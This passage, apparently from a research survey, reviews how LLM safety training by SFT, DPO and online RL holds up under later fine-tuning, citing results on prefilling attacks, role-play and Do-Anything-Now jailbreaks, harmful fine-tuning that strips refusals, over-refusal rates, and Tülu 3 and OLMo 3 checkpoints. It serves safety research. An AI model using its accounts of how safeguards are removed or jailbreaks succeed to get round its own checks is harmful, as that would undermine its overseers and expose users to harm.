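The last row shows the results of RECAP, a method that supplies harmful openings during training. Half of the safety prompts came with up to 500 words of flawed reasoning, which the model had to continue. The reward still depended only on the final answer, and the algorithm updated the model only on tokens the model wrote. Prefilling then lowered the models' scores by only about one point. Since the reward was not new, the improvement came from changing where the model's answers started. The SFT model had no examples of recovering from harmful openings, so the experiment doesn't show whether SFT on such examples would have worked as well.

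The prefilled reasoning had to be flawed. When Peng and colleagues prefilled safe reasoning instead, the model did worse than with ordinary RL, presumably because it could earn the reward by following the text it was given. Prefilling every safety prompt also worked less well than prefilling half of them, since the model then never practiced starting safe reasoning by itself. For harmless prompts, the researchers prefilled reasoning that leaned toward refusing. The 8B model's helpfulness score on XSTest was 78.0% with ordinary RL and 91.9% with prefilling.

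The model trained with RECAP also recovered under stronger attacks. When the researchers replaced all of the 8B model's reasoning with unsafe text, 98.1% of its answers were still safe with RECAP, compared with 70.3% with ordinary RL. In another test, they told the model to start over and inserted the flawed reasoning again. After three rounds, 97.4% of answers were safe with RECAP, compared with 69.7% with ordinary RL.

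Changing the reward can help too. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewards safe reasoning and early recognition of harmful intent as well as a safe final answer. Under prefilling, its models scored 11.1 and 22.7 points higher than RECAP on a measure of safety awareness in the reasoning, even though they weren't trained on prefilled text. But that measure doesn't cover the final answer, and the combined reward traded some final-answer safety for safer reasoning.

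## What survives later fine-tuning

In the experiments below, the share of a model's safety that survives later fine-tuning ranges from about a tenth to nearly all. Much of that range comes from differences between models, tests and kinds of later training. None of the experiments shows whether safety from SFT, DPO or online RL lasts longest.

### Harmless instructions after SFT and DPO

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* trained some models to refuse with SFT and others with DPO, then fine-tuned them all on harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Before and after this fine-tuning, a judge rated the models' answers to the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench test set on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5. The researchers counted answers rated 3 or higher as harmful.

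After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the models gave harmful answers much more often. The Mistral model trained with DPO answered 0.06% of the requests harmfully before this fine-tuning and 75.40% afterwards. Vicuna, also trained with DPO, went from 7.56% to 48.53%. A Mistral model that had learned fixed refusals through SFT went from 23.87% to 86.50%.

These numbers are not enough to rank the two methods. The Mistral DPO model lost more safety than the SFT model (75 points against 63) but ended up safer, so the ranking depends on whether one compares the loss or the final level. The models also started from different checkpoints, the pretrained Mistral-7B for SFT and an instruction-tuned version for DPO. The SFT data contained 1,000 harmful requests among 9,000 ordinary instructions, while DPO used 10,000 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF.

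The experiment also has no control models that went through the Alpaca stage alone. Alpaca training might make a model more compliant whether or not it has had safety training, so it is unclear whether 86.50% means that some of the safety training survived or none of it.

The DPO results show that a good score before fine-tuning does not reliably predict a good score afterwards. Mistral started nearly perfect and ended far worse than Vicuna, although both had trained on the same dataset. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports similar damage in prefilling tests, where fine-tuning on harmless Alpaca data quickly made Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT less likely to refuse after a long prefilled stretch of a harmful answer.

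### How the wording of refusals affects retention

In a better-matched comparison, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* varied only the answers that SFT taught for harmful requests. Some models learned fixed refusals, drawn at random from a stock list. Others learned answers from an instruction-tuned version of the same model. A third group learned natural responses, which explain why the particular request is harmful and respond accordingly. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers before and after the Alpaca training, separated by a slash.

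| Answers taught | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusals | 49.3 / 74.8 | 23.9 / 86.5 | 41.9 / 79.8 |
| Instruction-tuned model's answers | 46.5 / 63.8 | 18.3 / 73.2 | 37.7 / 68.7 |
| Natural responses | 28.8 / 58.7 | 10.5 / 70.1 | 35.1 / 60.6 |

The models with natural responses ended up safest in every case, 16 to 19 points ahead of those with fixed refusals, but they had also started out safer. During the Alpaca training, their lead grew from 7 to 19 points on Llama, grew only slightly on Mistral, and shrank on Qwen. Natural wording clearly helped, but it did not always slow the loss of safety.

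The researchers repeated the test on Llama with grade-school mathematics instead of Alpaca. The refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% with fixed refusals and from 67.7% to 34.2% with natural responses. Mathematics training had barely affected Llama-2-7B-Chat in Qi and colleagues' experiment, so the same kind of harmless data can affect different models very differently.

The paper's explanation is that a stock refusal is an outlier, a string that the model would rarely write by itself and that hardly depends on the request. Models learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, within roughly 100 steps. Both also produced large gradients in the model's output layer, with norms of 58.6 and 54.4, against 7.3 for natural responses. Learning the stock phrase requires a large weight update that has little to do with the meaning of the request, which later training can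 easily undo.

To measure how unusual an answer is, the researchers used its perplexity under the original model,

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log \pi_0(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before safety training. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and with a probability of 0.05 it is 20. Models that gave lower-perplexity answers after safety training tended to lose less safety. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.67 within each pairing of model and dataset, but only 0.28 across all of them.

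The answers differ in length as well as perplexity. Among responses that a judge classed as refusals, the Llama model with natural responses averaged 71 words, and the model with fixed refusals averaged 17. A DPO experiment on Alpaca-7B controlled more of these differences by choosing the preferred answers from one shared pool of the model's own safe responses.

| Preferred answer | Harmful answers after DPO | After Alpaca training |
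|---|---|---|
| Random safe answer | 11.92% | 60.95% |
| Safe answer with lowest perplexity | 14.81% | 58.63% |
| Safe answer with highest perplexity | 12.88% | 65.82% |

The model trained on the least surprising answers was the least safe after DPO and the safest after the Alpaca training. The differences are small next to the overall loss of 44 to 53 points, so choosing better answers is at most a partial remedy. (The rates after DPO are also much lower than in the paper's main experiment with this model, so only the comparison within the table is informative.)

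A larger share of safety data also helped. When the researchers kept the number of safety examples at 1,000 and used fewer ordinary instructions, retention improved faster than the safety measured before the later training.

### Measuring how much safety persists

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, reached a much more hopeful conclusion. The experiment used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model uses simulated tools. Most requests are legitimate but can be handled unsafely. For example, when a user asks to increase a patient's dose of a drug without giving the amount, a safe model asks for it or looks it up, while an unsafe one guesses. Evaluator models score safety and helpfulness separately, each on a scale from 0 to 3.

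Plaut trained four instruction-tuned models with DPO, first on pairs ranked by safety and then on pairs ranked by helpfulness. Other copies had only one of the two stages. The share of the safety gain that persists is

$$\text{Persist} = \frac{\text{Safety}(S,H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

Here $S$ is the model with safety training only, $H$ is the model with helpfulness training only, and $S,H$ is the model with safety training followed by helpfulness training. A value of 1 means helpfulness training removed none of the safety gain, and 0 means the model is no safer than if it had never had safety training.

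For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with $\beta = 0.05$, the safety scores, averaged over two evaluators, were 2.46 for $S$, 1.495 for $H$ and 2.39 for $S,H$. This gives

$$\text{Persist} = \frac{2.39 - 1.495}{2.46 - 1.495} = \frac{0.895}{0.965} \approx 0.93$$

Across the four models, persistence averaged 0.84, both with this $\beta$ and with $\beta = 0.1$. When the order was reversed and safety training came second, almost none of the earlier helpfulness gain survived, with averages of 0.11 and 0.04.

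The second stage may have been too weak to remove much of the safety gain, whatever method produced that gain. Plaut considers this unlikely but doesn't rule it out, and the scores give some reason to suspect it. At $\beta = 0.05$, safety training raised the average safety score by about 1.0, but the helpfulness training that followed raised helpfulness by only 0.14. When Llama had helpfulness training alone, its helpfulness fell from 2.26 to 1.95. Phi-4 gained the most helpfulness in the second stage (0.32) and kept the smallest share of its safety gain (0.76).

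### DPO under benign fine-tuning and jailbreaks

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) used jailbreaks to test how well protection survives later fine-tuning. They trained three instruction-tuned models with DPO on 5,406 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, then fine-tuned them on 20,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. They compared DPO with three methods that leave the weights unchanged and steer the model's internal activations while it generates text. On average, DPO gave the strongest protection both before and after the Alpaca training, but its attack success rate also rose the most. Under AIM, a role-play jailbreak, it rose from 2.7% to 43.6%.

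The researchers also fine-tuned the original models on Alpaca without DPO, a control that *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* lacks. Under AIM, the ASR of these models rose from 41.1% to 73.5%. The DPO models' ASR was 38 points lower than theirs before Alpaca training and still 30 points lower after it, so most of the increase in the DPO models' ASR reflects a general effect of Alpaca training.

The control also makes it possible to apply the persistence formula, with 100% minus the ASR as the safety score and Alpaca training as $H$. The table applies it to AIM and to refusal suppression, a jailbreak that discourages the usual wording of a refusal. It gives ASRs as percentages before and after Alpaca training.

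| Attack | Model | Without DPO | With DPO | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 83.3 / 84.9 | 1.3 / 41.0 | 0.53 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6 / 39.3 | 0.0 / 2.9 | 0.93 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 23.3 / 96.2 | 6.7 / 86.9 | 0.10 |
| Refusal suppression | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.9 / 51.9 | 0.3 / 17.0 | 0.68 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7 / 35.8 | 0.0 / 14.7 | 0.59 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 21.7 / 30.4 | 4.8 / 13.1 | 0.68 |

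Persistence, computed from the average ASRs, is 0.42 for AIM and 0.65 for refusal suppression. The low figure for AIM comes largely from Qwen2.5-14B, which lost nearly all its protection against AIM but kept about two thirds of its protection against refusal suppression. Persistence depends on the attack as well as the model, so a single score can be misleading. Most of these results come from single training runs, so some of the variation may be chance.

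Some of the lost refusals were unwanted. On harmless XSTest questions, the DPO models' average refusal rate fell from 27.7% to 17.5%, close to the 16.9% of the models trained only on Alpaca.

A separate monitor can make up for some of the lost safety. When Guan and colleagues used one to block answers that looked harmful, the average ASR of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B DPO model fell from 50.0% to 4.2%, while over-refusal rose from 10.8% to 12.4%.

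### Why the two DPO experiments disagree

The disagreement with Plaut is smaller than it first appears. Both experiments include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On ToolEmu, its persistence was 0.93 with the lower $\beta$ and 0.89 with the higher. In the chat setting, it was 0.93 under AIM and 0.59 under refusal suppression. The two 0.93 figures measure quite different things, so the match may be a coincidence, but persistence was not always poor in the chat setting.

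Several differences in design could explain the rest. ToolEmu tests careful use of tools, which conflicts less with helpfulness than refusing does. A model that offers the user clear options before acting typically scores 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, while one that refuses outright typically scores 3 and 0. Helpfulness training should therefore be less likely to remove caution than to remove refusals.

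The later training also used different losses. Plaut used DPO again, with the safety-trained model as the reference, so the loss discouraged large departures from safe behavior. Guan and colleagues used SFT, which has no reference model. The reference model can't fully explain Plaut's result, because the first DPO stage also had one and still changed behavior a great deal. To separate these causes, researchers would need to run both kinds of later training on the same safety-trained model and test the resulting models on both kinds of safety.

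### Changing the objective of the later training

Vennemeyer and colleagues studied later training directly by fine-tuning instruction-tuned models on harmless subjects with six objectives. Three were SFT, DPO and ORPO, and a fourth used a loss with a KL penalty. The other two changed the prompts. Conditional fine-tuning puts a control token such as "safe" before the prompt, in both training and use. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behavior to half of the training prompts, so that the model might link bad behavior to such requests.

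Their averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct don't support their conclusion that SFT and DPO consistently make models more vulnerable than the other objectives, especially on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. The table gives the ASR in percent, averaged over five jailbreaks and all amounts of training, with 95% confidence intervals of ±1.0 to ±1.9 points.

| Objective of later training | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
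|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| KL penalty | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |

On mathematics, SFT ranks second best and DPO third, and the model with the KL penalty is the worst. On engineering, DPO is nearly tied for first. SFT has the highest ASR on cybersecurity and ties for the highest on law, but in both subjects the intervals for all six objectives overlap. The clearest differences are on mathematics, where ORPO and SFT both do better than the KL penalty, and ORPO also does better than both prompt-based methods.

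The case against SFT and DPO rests instead on how vulnerability grows with training. With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of mathematics, all six objectives gave similar ASRs. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens the ASRs had diverged, and SFT and DPO showed the steepest increases. An average over all amounts of training can hide this pattern, so the claim may well hold for long training runs even though it doesn't hold for the averages.

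ORPO's advantage also came with much lower accuracy. After fine-tuning on 800,000 tokens of mathematics, the ORPO model had an ASR of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the problems. The model with inoculation prompting had an ASR only 0.6 points higher, at 9.3%, and solved 73.5% of the problems, 13.5 points more.

The KL penalty did surprisingly poorly, given that it discourages moving away from the original model and so should protect its safety. Its weight was only 0.001, which may have been too small to matter. The paper's formula also subtracts the penalty from a loss that training minimizes, which would reward moving away from the original, but this is probably a misprint. The DPO and ORPO models may also have had an advantage, because only they were trained on unsafe answers labeled as worse.

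Another sign of drift, besides jailbreaks, was that some models agreed more often with statements expressing narcissism, psychopathy or a willingness to manipulate people. This happened after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens in the models trained with SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting, while the ORPO and KL models showed no significant change. Inoculation prompting thus seemed to help against jailbreaks in long runs but did not prevent this increase.

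### Why online RL may change a model less

None of these experiments used online RL for either the safety training or the later training. However, there is good evidence that RL on a new task disturbs a model's other abilities less than SFT does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings each for SFT and GRPO. They then compared models that did equally well on the new task. The GRPO models kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, while the SFT models lost more as they improved on it.

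*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same in four Llama and Qwen models. The table shows the two larger models' gain on the new task and average loss on the others, in percentage points.

| Model | New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
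| | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Two of the tests included in the average loss measure safety, and one of those uses jailbreaks. GRPO's average losses were so close to zero that safety could have dropped a lot only if scores on other tests had risen by as much. This suggests that a company will damage a model's refusals less if it adapts the model with online RL than with SFT. The result doesn't show what happens in a full training pipeline, where a model can lose refusals during the developer's own DPO or RL stage.

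Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the model. Most tasks have many acceptable answers, and RL reinforces those that the model already gives. If $p$ is the model's original distribution over answers, the closest distribution that always gives an acceptable answer is $p$ with the unacceptable answers removed and the rest scaled up. Its distance from the original is

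$$\min_{q} D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = -\log P$$

where $P$ is the probability that the original model gives an acceptable answer. Suppose a model meets a harmful request with a short refusal 40% of the time, an explained refusal 10% of the time, and compliance the other 50%. The closest safe model gives the short refusal 80% of the time and the explained one 20%, at a distance of $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. SFT on a stock refusal that the model originally gave 0.1% of the time leads to a model at a distance of $-\log 0.001 = 6.9$.

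Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the acceptable model closest to the original, among those it can represent. That model may still be far away if the original rarely refuses. At a 1% refusal rate, the distance is at least 4.6 nats of KL divergence, whatever the training method. RL should therefore have its greatest advantage on models that already refuse fairly often.

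In their experiments, the KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting well, explaining 96% of the variation in a toy image task and 71% in the language models. Changes in the weights were much poorer predictors. In the toy task, SFT could even cause less forgetting than RL when the researchers used the labels closest to what the model already predicted. Forgetting depended on how far the trained model ended up from the original, and RL tends to keep it close.

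Chen and colleagues agree that the source of the answers is the main cause of forgetting, but found that KL divergence and forgetting are not always linked. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group, learned less than those trained with GRPO on most tasks but also forgot little. SFT on correct answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but SFT caused little or none when the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass over the data.

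DPO probably behaves like SFT here. Shenfeld and colleagues tested SimPO, an offline preference method similar to DPO but without a reference model, on science questions. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT, even though it trained on wrong answers as well as right ones. The answers in that experiment came from outside sources, so DPO on a model's own recent answers might cause less forgetting.

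### Is a small change easier to undo?

The argument so far is about later training, or about what safety training does to other abilities, and doesn't cover how long the safety itself will last. If online RL teaches a model to refuse by changing it only a little, the refusals could be either more fragile or more durable.

Refusals trained with RL could be more fragile because later fine-tuning has a smaller change to reverse. Suppose one method cuts the probability of a harmful answer to 1% and another cuts it to 0.001%. To bring that probability back to 50%, the answer's log-odds must rise by 4.6 in the first model and by 11.5 in the second. If each answer is a single choice with its own score, SFT on the harmful answer pushes with nearly constant strength while that answer is unlikely, so the second model's training would take about two and a half times as many steps to undo. RL also preserves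 what a model could do before, including complying with harmful requests if it used to do so.

This reasoning fits harmful fine-tuning best, because it trains the model directly toward compliance. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals only as a side effect, so the distance back to compliance may matter less than how closely the refusals are tied to abilities that the later training does not change.

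That would favor small changes, and the experiments on wording partly support this. In the DPO runs on Alpaca-7B, the preferred answers closest to what the model already wrote lasted best, and the most unusual ones lasted worst. But those runs varied the answers within a single method. Neither Shenfeld and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested whether a smaller change to a model is harder to reverse, so it is still unknown how well refusals learned through online RL last.

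### Harmful fine-tuning

To compare how well each method's safety training survives later fine-tuning, researchers could train copies of one model with SFT, DPO and online RL until they refuse equally often, then fine-tune each copy on the same harmful examples. A literature search found no such study. The models in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* would suit this test, but the paper's main evaluation uses only prompt-based attacks.

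Most existing studies compare defenses or attacks on a single safety-trained model. In *Safety Anchor* (2026), models without a defense reached an average harmful score of 70.7 after harmful fine-tuning, which the researchers describe as a complete collapse of the models' safeguards. With the paper's defense, the average stayed below 10 even when 30% of the fine-tuning data were harmful. Neither result shows which kind of safety training is hardest to remove.

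*Token Buncher* (2025) compared SFT and online RL as ways of removing safety, using Qwen2.5 and Ministral models. RL made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests than SFT did, and it did less damage to their general abilities. The RL-trained models also gave more correct answers on complex harmful tasks. This result would be expected from the work on forgetting, since a method that changes one behavior and spares the rest can remove refusals as well as teach them.

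## Safety scores at each stage of Tülu 3 and OLMo

Developers usually keep training a model after the stage that teaches it to refuse, so it can lose refusals before release. The Allen Institute for AI releases checkpoints of its Tülu and OLMo models from each training stage, which lets researchers see where this happens. In Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, SFT made the models much safer, DPO undid part of that gain, and RL recovered the loss only in some cases. But these DPO stages largely targeted other skills. When another group ran SFT and then DPO with safety data on a finished OLMo 3 model, the DPO step made it safer.

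### Where safety data enters the Tülu 3 recipe

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained the pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters using SFT, then DPO, then RLVR.

Most of the safety training happens in the SFT stage, where about 111,000 of the 939,000 prompts (12%) teach the model what to refuse and what not to. The safety prompts from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix are direct requests and jailbreaks, both harmful and harmless. CoCoNot adds other requests that a model shouldn't simply comply with, such as incomplete questions. It also includes contrasting harmless prompts, which helped to prevent over-refusal.

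When the researchers trained the 8B model without these datasets, its safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7 out of 100, while most other skills stayed about the same. The model still learned many refusals from the general data, probably because GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote much of it and refuse harmful requests themselves.

Safety has a much smaller role in the DPO stage. Four models each answer every prompt, and GPT-4o rates each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not on harmlessness. The answer with the highest average becomes the chosen one, and a random answer with a lower average becomes the rejected one.

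Taken literally, the rating guidelines can favor compliance with a harmful request. An answer that ignores the task gets 1 for instruction-following, and one that declines to answer gets 3 for honesty. If a refusal also got 2 for helpfulness and 5 for truthfulness, it would average 2.75, while an accurate answer to the harmful request could get 5 on all four and become the chosen answer. GPT-4o may rate refusals higher than the guidelines call for, so it is unclear how often this happened.

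The final mixture for the 8B model has about 271,000 pairs and no part devoted to safety. Its safety prompts are among the 116,000 pairs that reuse prompts from SFT. Lambert and colleagues tried a mixture with CoCoNot prompts, but it averaged 61.2 across all skills, compared with 62.3 for the best mixture they tested. The mixtures also differed in other ways, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of CoCoNot itself.

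The researchers used a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-probability gain by the answer's length:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\,\rho_\theta(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\,\rho_\theta(y_l)\right)\right]$$

Length normalization counters the tendency of judges to prefer long answers, but it also gives each token of a short answer more weight. With $\beta = 5$, as in Tülu 3, the loss pushes down every token of a rejected answer with a weight proportional to $5/|y_l|$, which is 0.25 for a refusal of 20 tokens and 0.0125 for an answer of 400 tokens. If some of the rejected answers were short refusals, the loss would have pushed down the probability of their wording especially strongly.

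The last stage, RLVR, uses no safety data, so any change in safety at this stage is a side effect. RLVR trains the model with PPO on about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as the number of paragraphs. A correct answer earns a reward of 10 and any other answer earns 0.

### Tülu 3 scores by stage

Lambert and colleagues measured safety with six test sets. A classifier called WildGuard labeled each answer as a refusal or as compliance, and the score is the percentage of requests that the model handled correctly. The model should refuse harmful requests, but XSTest and WildJailbreakTest also include harmless ones, which it should answer. The Do-Anything-Now set combines harmful requests from HarmBench with a family of jailbreaks that tell the model to act as an AI without restrictions.

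| Test set | 8B: SFT | 8B: DPO | 8B: final | 70B: SFT | 70B: DPO | 70B: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 91.1 | 94.9 | 92.4 |
| WildGuardTest | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 95.3 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 93.7 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
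| WildJailbreakTest | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 | 88.6 | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| Average | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

Most of the drop in the average safety score came from DPO, which lowered it by 5.9 points at 8B and 5.4 at 70B. RLVR lowered it by another 1.7 and 0.7 points. DPO had this effect even though it used a tenth of SFT's learning rate and made only one pass over its data.

Safety scores fell mostly on jailbreak prompts. The 8B model refused about 265 of the 300 prompts in the Do-Anything-Now set after SFT, 209 after DPO and 186 at the end of training. This set accounts for more than half of the fall in the 8B model's average safety score and about 70% of the fall in the 70B model's. Scores on WildGuardTest, where just over half of the prompts are direct requests, hardly changed.

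XSTest scores, by contrast, ended higher than after SFT at both model sizes. More than half of the XSTest prompts are harmless, so the later stages may have reduced over-refusal. If so, the models lost some resistance to jailbreaks but became a little better at recognizing harmless requests. However, the XSTest score combines harmless and harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the increase.

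The SFT scores may also somewhat overstate safety. WildGuardTest and WildJailbreakTest come from the same projects as two of the SFT datasets, although the researchers removed training examples that overlapped with the tests. They also held out no safety tests during development. Scores fell furthest on Do-Anything-Now and JailbreakTrigger, which do not come from those projects. But the WildJailbreakTest score also fell by nearly 8 points at 8B, so using SFT data from the same project as a test doesn't guarantee that safety on that test will last.

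One possible reason the Do-Anything-Now scores fell so far is that these jailbreaks are themselves detailed instructions, and the later stages trained the models to follow instructions closely. About 35% of the 8B model's DPO pairs were designed for this, compared with only about 23% of the 70B model's. But the 70B model's score fell further in the DPO stage, so the amount of such data can't be the whole explanation. Likelihood displacement, where DPO makes the chosen answers less likely too, could also have contributed.

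The small effect of RLVR fits the finding that RL on a new task does little damage to a model's other abilities. At 70B, the KL divergence from the DPO model stayed well below 1 throughout the run, and safety barely changed. At 405B, the average safety score was 87.7 after SFT, 85.5 after DPO and 86.7 after RLVR. The 8B model is a partial exception, because it lost 23 refusals on Do-Anything-Now even though its average safety score changed little.

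Even at their lowest, the Tülu models had higher average safety scores than Meta's chat models built on the same pretrained checkpoints. The final 8B model averaged 85.5, against 75.2 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the 70B model averaged 88.3, against 76.5 for Meta's. But Meta's 70B model resisted Do-Anything-Now better, scoring 80.0 against 67.7.

The developers also had good reasons to accept the loss. DPO raised the 8B model's score from 12.4 to 33.5 on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model's average over all skills, including safety, rose from 60.6 to 64.7.

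### The OLMo 3 branches

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained several kinds of model from the same pretrained checkpoint. OLMo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, while OLMo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and RL, but with different data. The Instruct preference data, for instance, include multi-turn conversations and encourage short answers. RL in OLMo 3 also covers more than in Tülu 3, adding coding and general chat prompts. A third group, RL-Zero, skips SFT and DPO and applies RL directly to the pretrained model.

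Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested all twelve 7B checkpoints on 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer gave substantive help with the request. The researchers also used SORRY-Bench's own judge, a version of Mistral-7B that classifies whether an answer fulfills the request. The table shows percentages, and lower is safer.

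| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench: unsafe | AILuminate: unsafe | SORRY-Bench: fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.0 | 35.4 | 55.4 |
| Instruct, SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 | 14.2 |
| Instruct, DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 | 24.9 |
| Instruct, RL | 3.9 | 9.8 | 24.1 |
| Think, SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 |
| Think, DPO | 12.2 | 18.2 | 46.3 |
| Think, RL | 7.6 | 15.3 | 34.6 |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1 | 39.2 | 44.1 |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7 | 32.8 | 47.3 |
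| RL-Zero, instruction-following | 10.3 | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| RL-Zero, general | 55.7 | 59.3 | 89.0 |
| RL-Zero, mix | 20.2 | 25.8 | 37.2 |

In both main branches, the model after SFT was far safer than the pretrained one. The size of that gap is uncertain because the pretrained model received requests as plain text to continue, while the other models received them in a chat format. DPO then made the models less safe in both branches, on both benchmarks and according to both judges.

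In the Think branch, RL lowered the unsafe rate on both benchmarks, and the final model did slightly better than the SFT model on SORRY-Bench. In the Instruct branch, RL lowered the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench but raised it on AILuminate.

Several of these differences are too small to mean much. On SORRY-Bench, the Instruct model gave about 13 unsafe answers after SFT, 23 after DPO and 17 after RL. When Latif and colleagues ran the SFT model again with the same settings, its unsafe rate was 3.9% instead of 3.0%, a difference equal to the gap between the SFT and RL models. The AILuminate results are more reliable. Unsafe answers rose from about 58 after SFT to 107 after DPO, while the SFT model's rate moved only from 4.8% to 5.4% in the repeat run. There is therefore good evidence that the Instruct model became less safe after SFT, but little evidence that RL reversed this.

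The final Think model was less safe than the final Instruct model by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. This may be due to the difference in training data or to the reasoning itself. Latif and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights. Turning reasoning on raised the unsafe rate at all four sizes, by 1.7 to 9.1 points, although the increase was not statistically significant for the largest model. Reasoning can therefore make a model's answers less safe even when the training is the same.

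### RL straight from the pretrained model

The RL-Zero models allow a more controlled comparison than the other checkpoints because they share a pretrained model and a general RL approach, and differ mainly in their prompts and rewards. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench range from 10.3% to 55.7%, compared with 39.0% for the pretrained model. Online RL can evidently make the same model much safer or much less safe, depending on what it rewards.

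The general model was the least safe of all twelve checkpoints, fulfilling 89.0% of the harmful requests according to SORRY-Bench's own judge. One would expect this if its reward favored helpful answers and did little to encourage refusals. A pretrained model often fails to answer a request because it hasn't learned to act as an assistant, and RL on general requests can teach it to do so without teaching it which requests to refuse.

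It is harder to explain why the model trained to follow precise instructions did so well. It may have learned to refuse, but that would be a strange result of rewarding answers for meeting constraints on their form. Or it may have learned to write text that meets those constraints but contains little useful information. Latif and colleagues warn, in another part of their tests, that a model may fulfill few requests because it fails at the task rather than because it refuses. They tested the OLMo models only on harmful requests, so the results can't distinguish a careful model from an unhelpful one.

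Even the safest RL-Zero model gave unsafe answers more often than the Instruct model did after SFT alone. The RL-Zero models were trained for other skills, so this doesn't show that SFT teaches refusal better than RL. The RL models that did well in earlier experiments, such as those from Carnegie Mellon, were trained with a reward that scored the safety of their answers.

### DPO with safety data

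A further experiment on OLMo 3 shows that DPO after SFT can also help. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) trained the finished 7B Instruct model for two more rounds on a multilingual safety dataset. To build the dataset, they replaced the harmful words in English requests with blanks, translated these templates and filled the blanks with harmful or harmless terms. The dataset therefore includes harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones.

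They first applied SFT with refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests and some general instructions, then DPO with pairs sampled from the SFT model. They did the same with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and with Apertus, an open Swiss model. The table gives the ASR and the over-refusal rate in percent, averaged over many languages. The first and third columns of numbers are based on requests derived from HarmBench, and the others on requests derived from WildGuardMix.

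| Model | Training | HarmBench ASR | WildGuardMix ASR | HarmBench over-refusal | WildGuardMix over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | None added | 21.5 | 15.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| | SFT | 4.3 | 1.5 | 28.4 | 20.2 |
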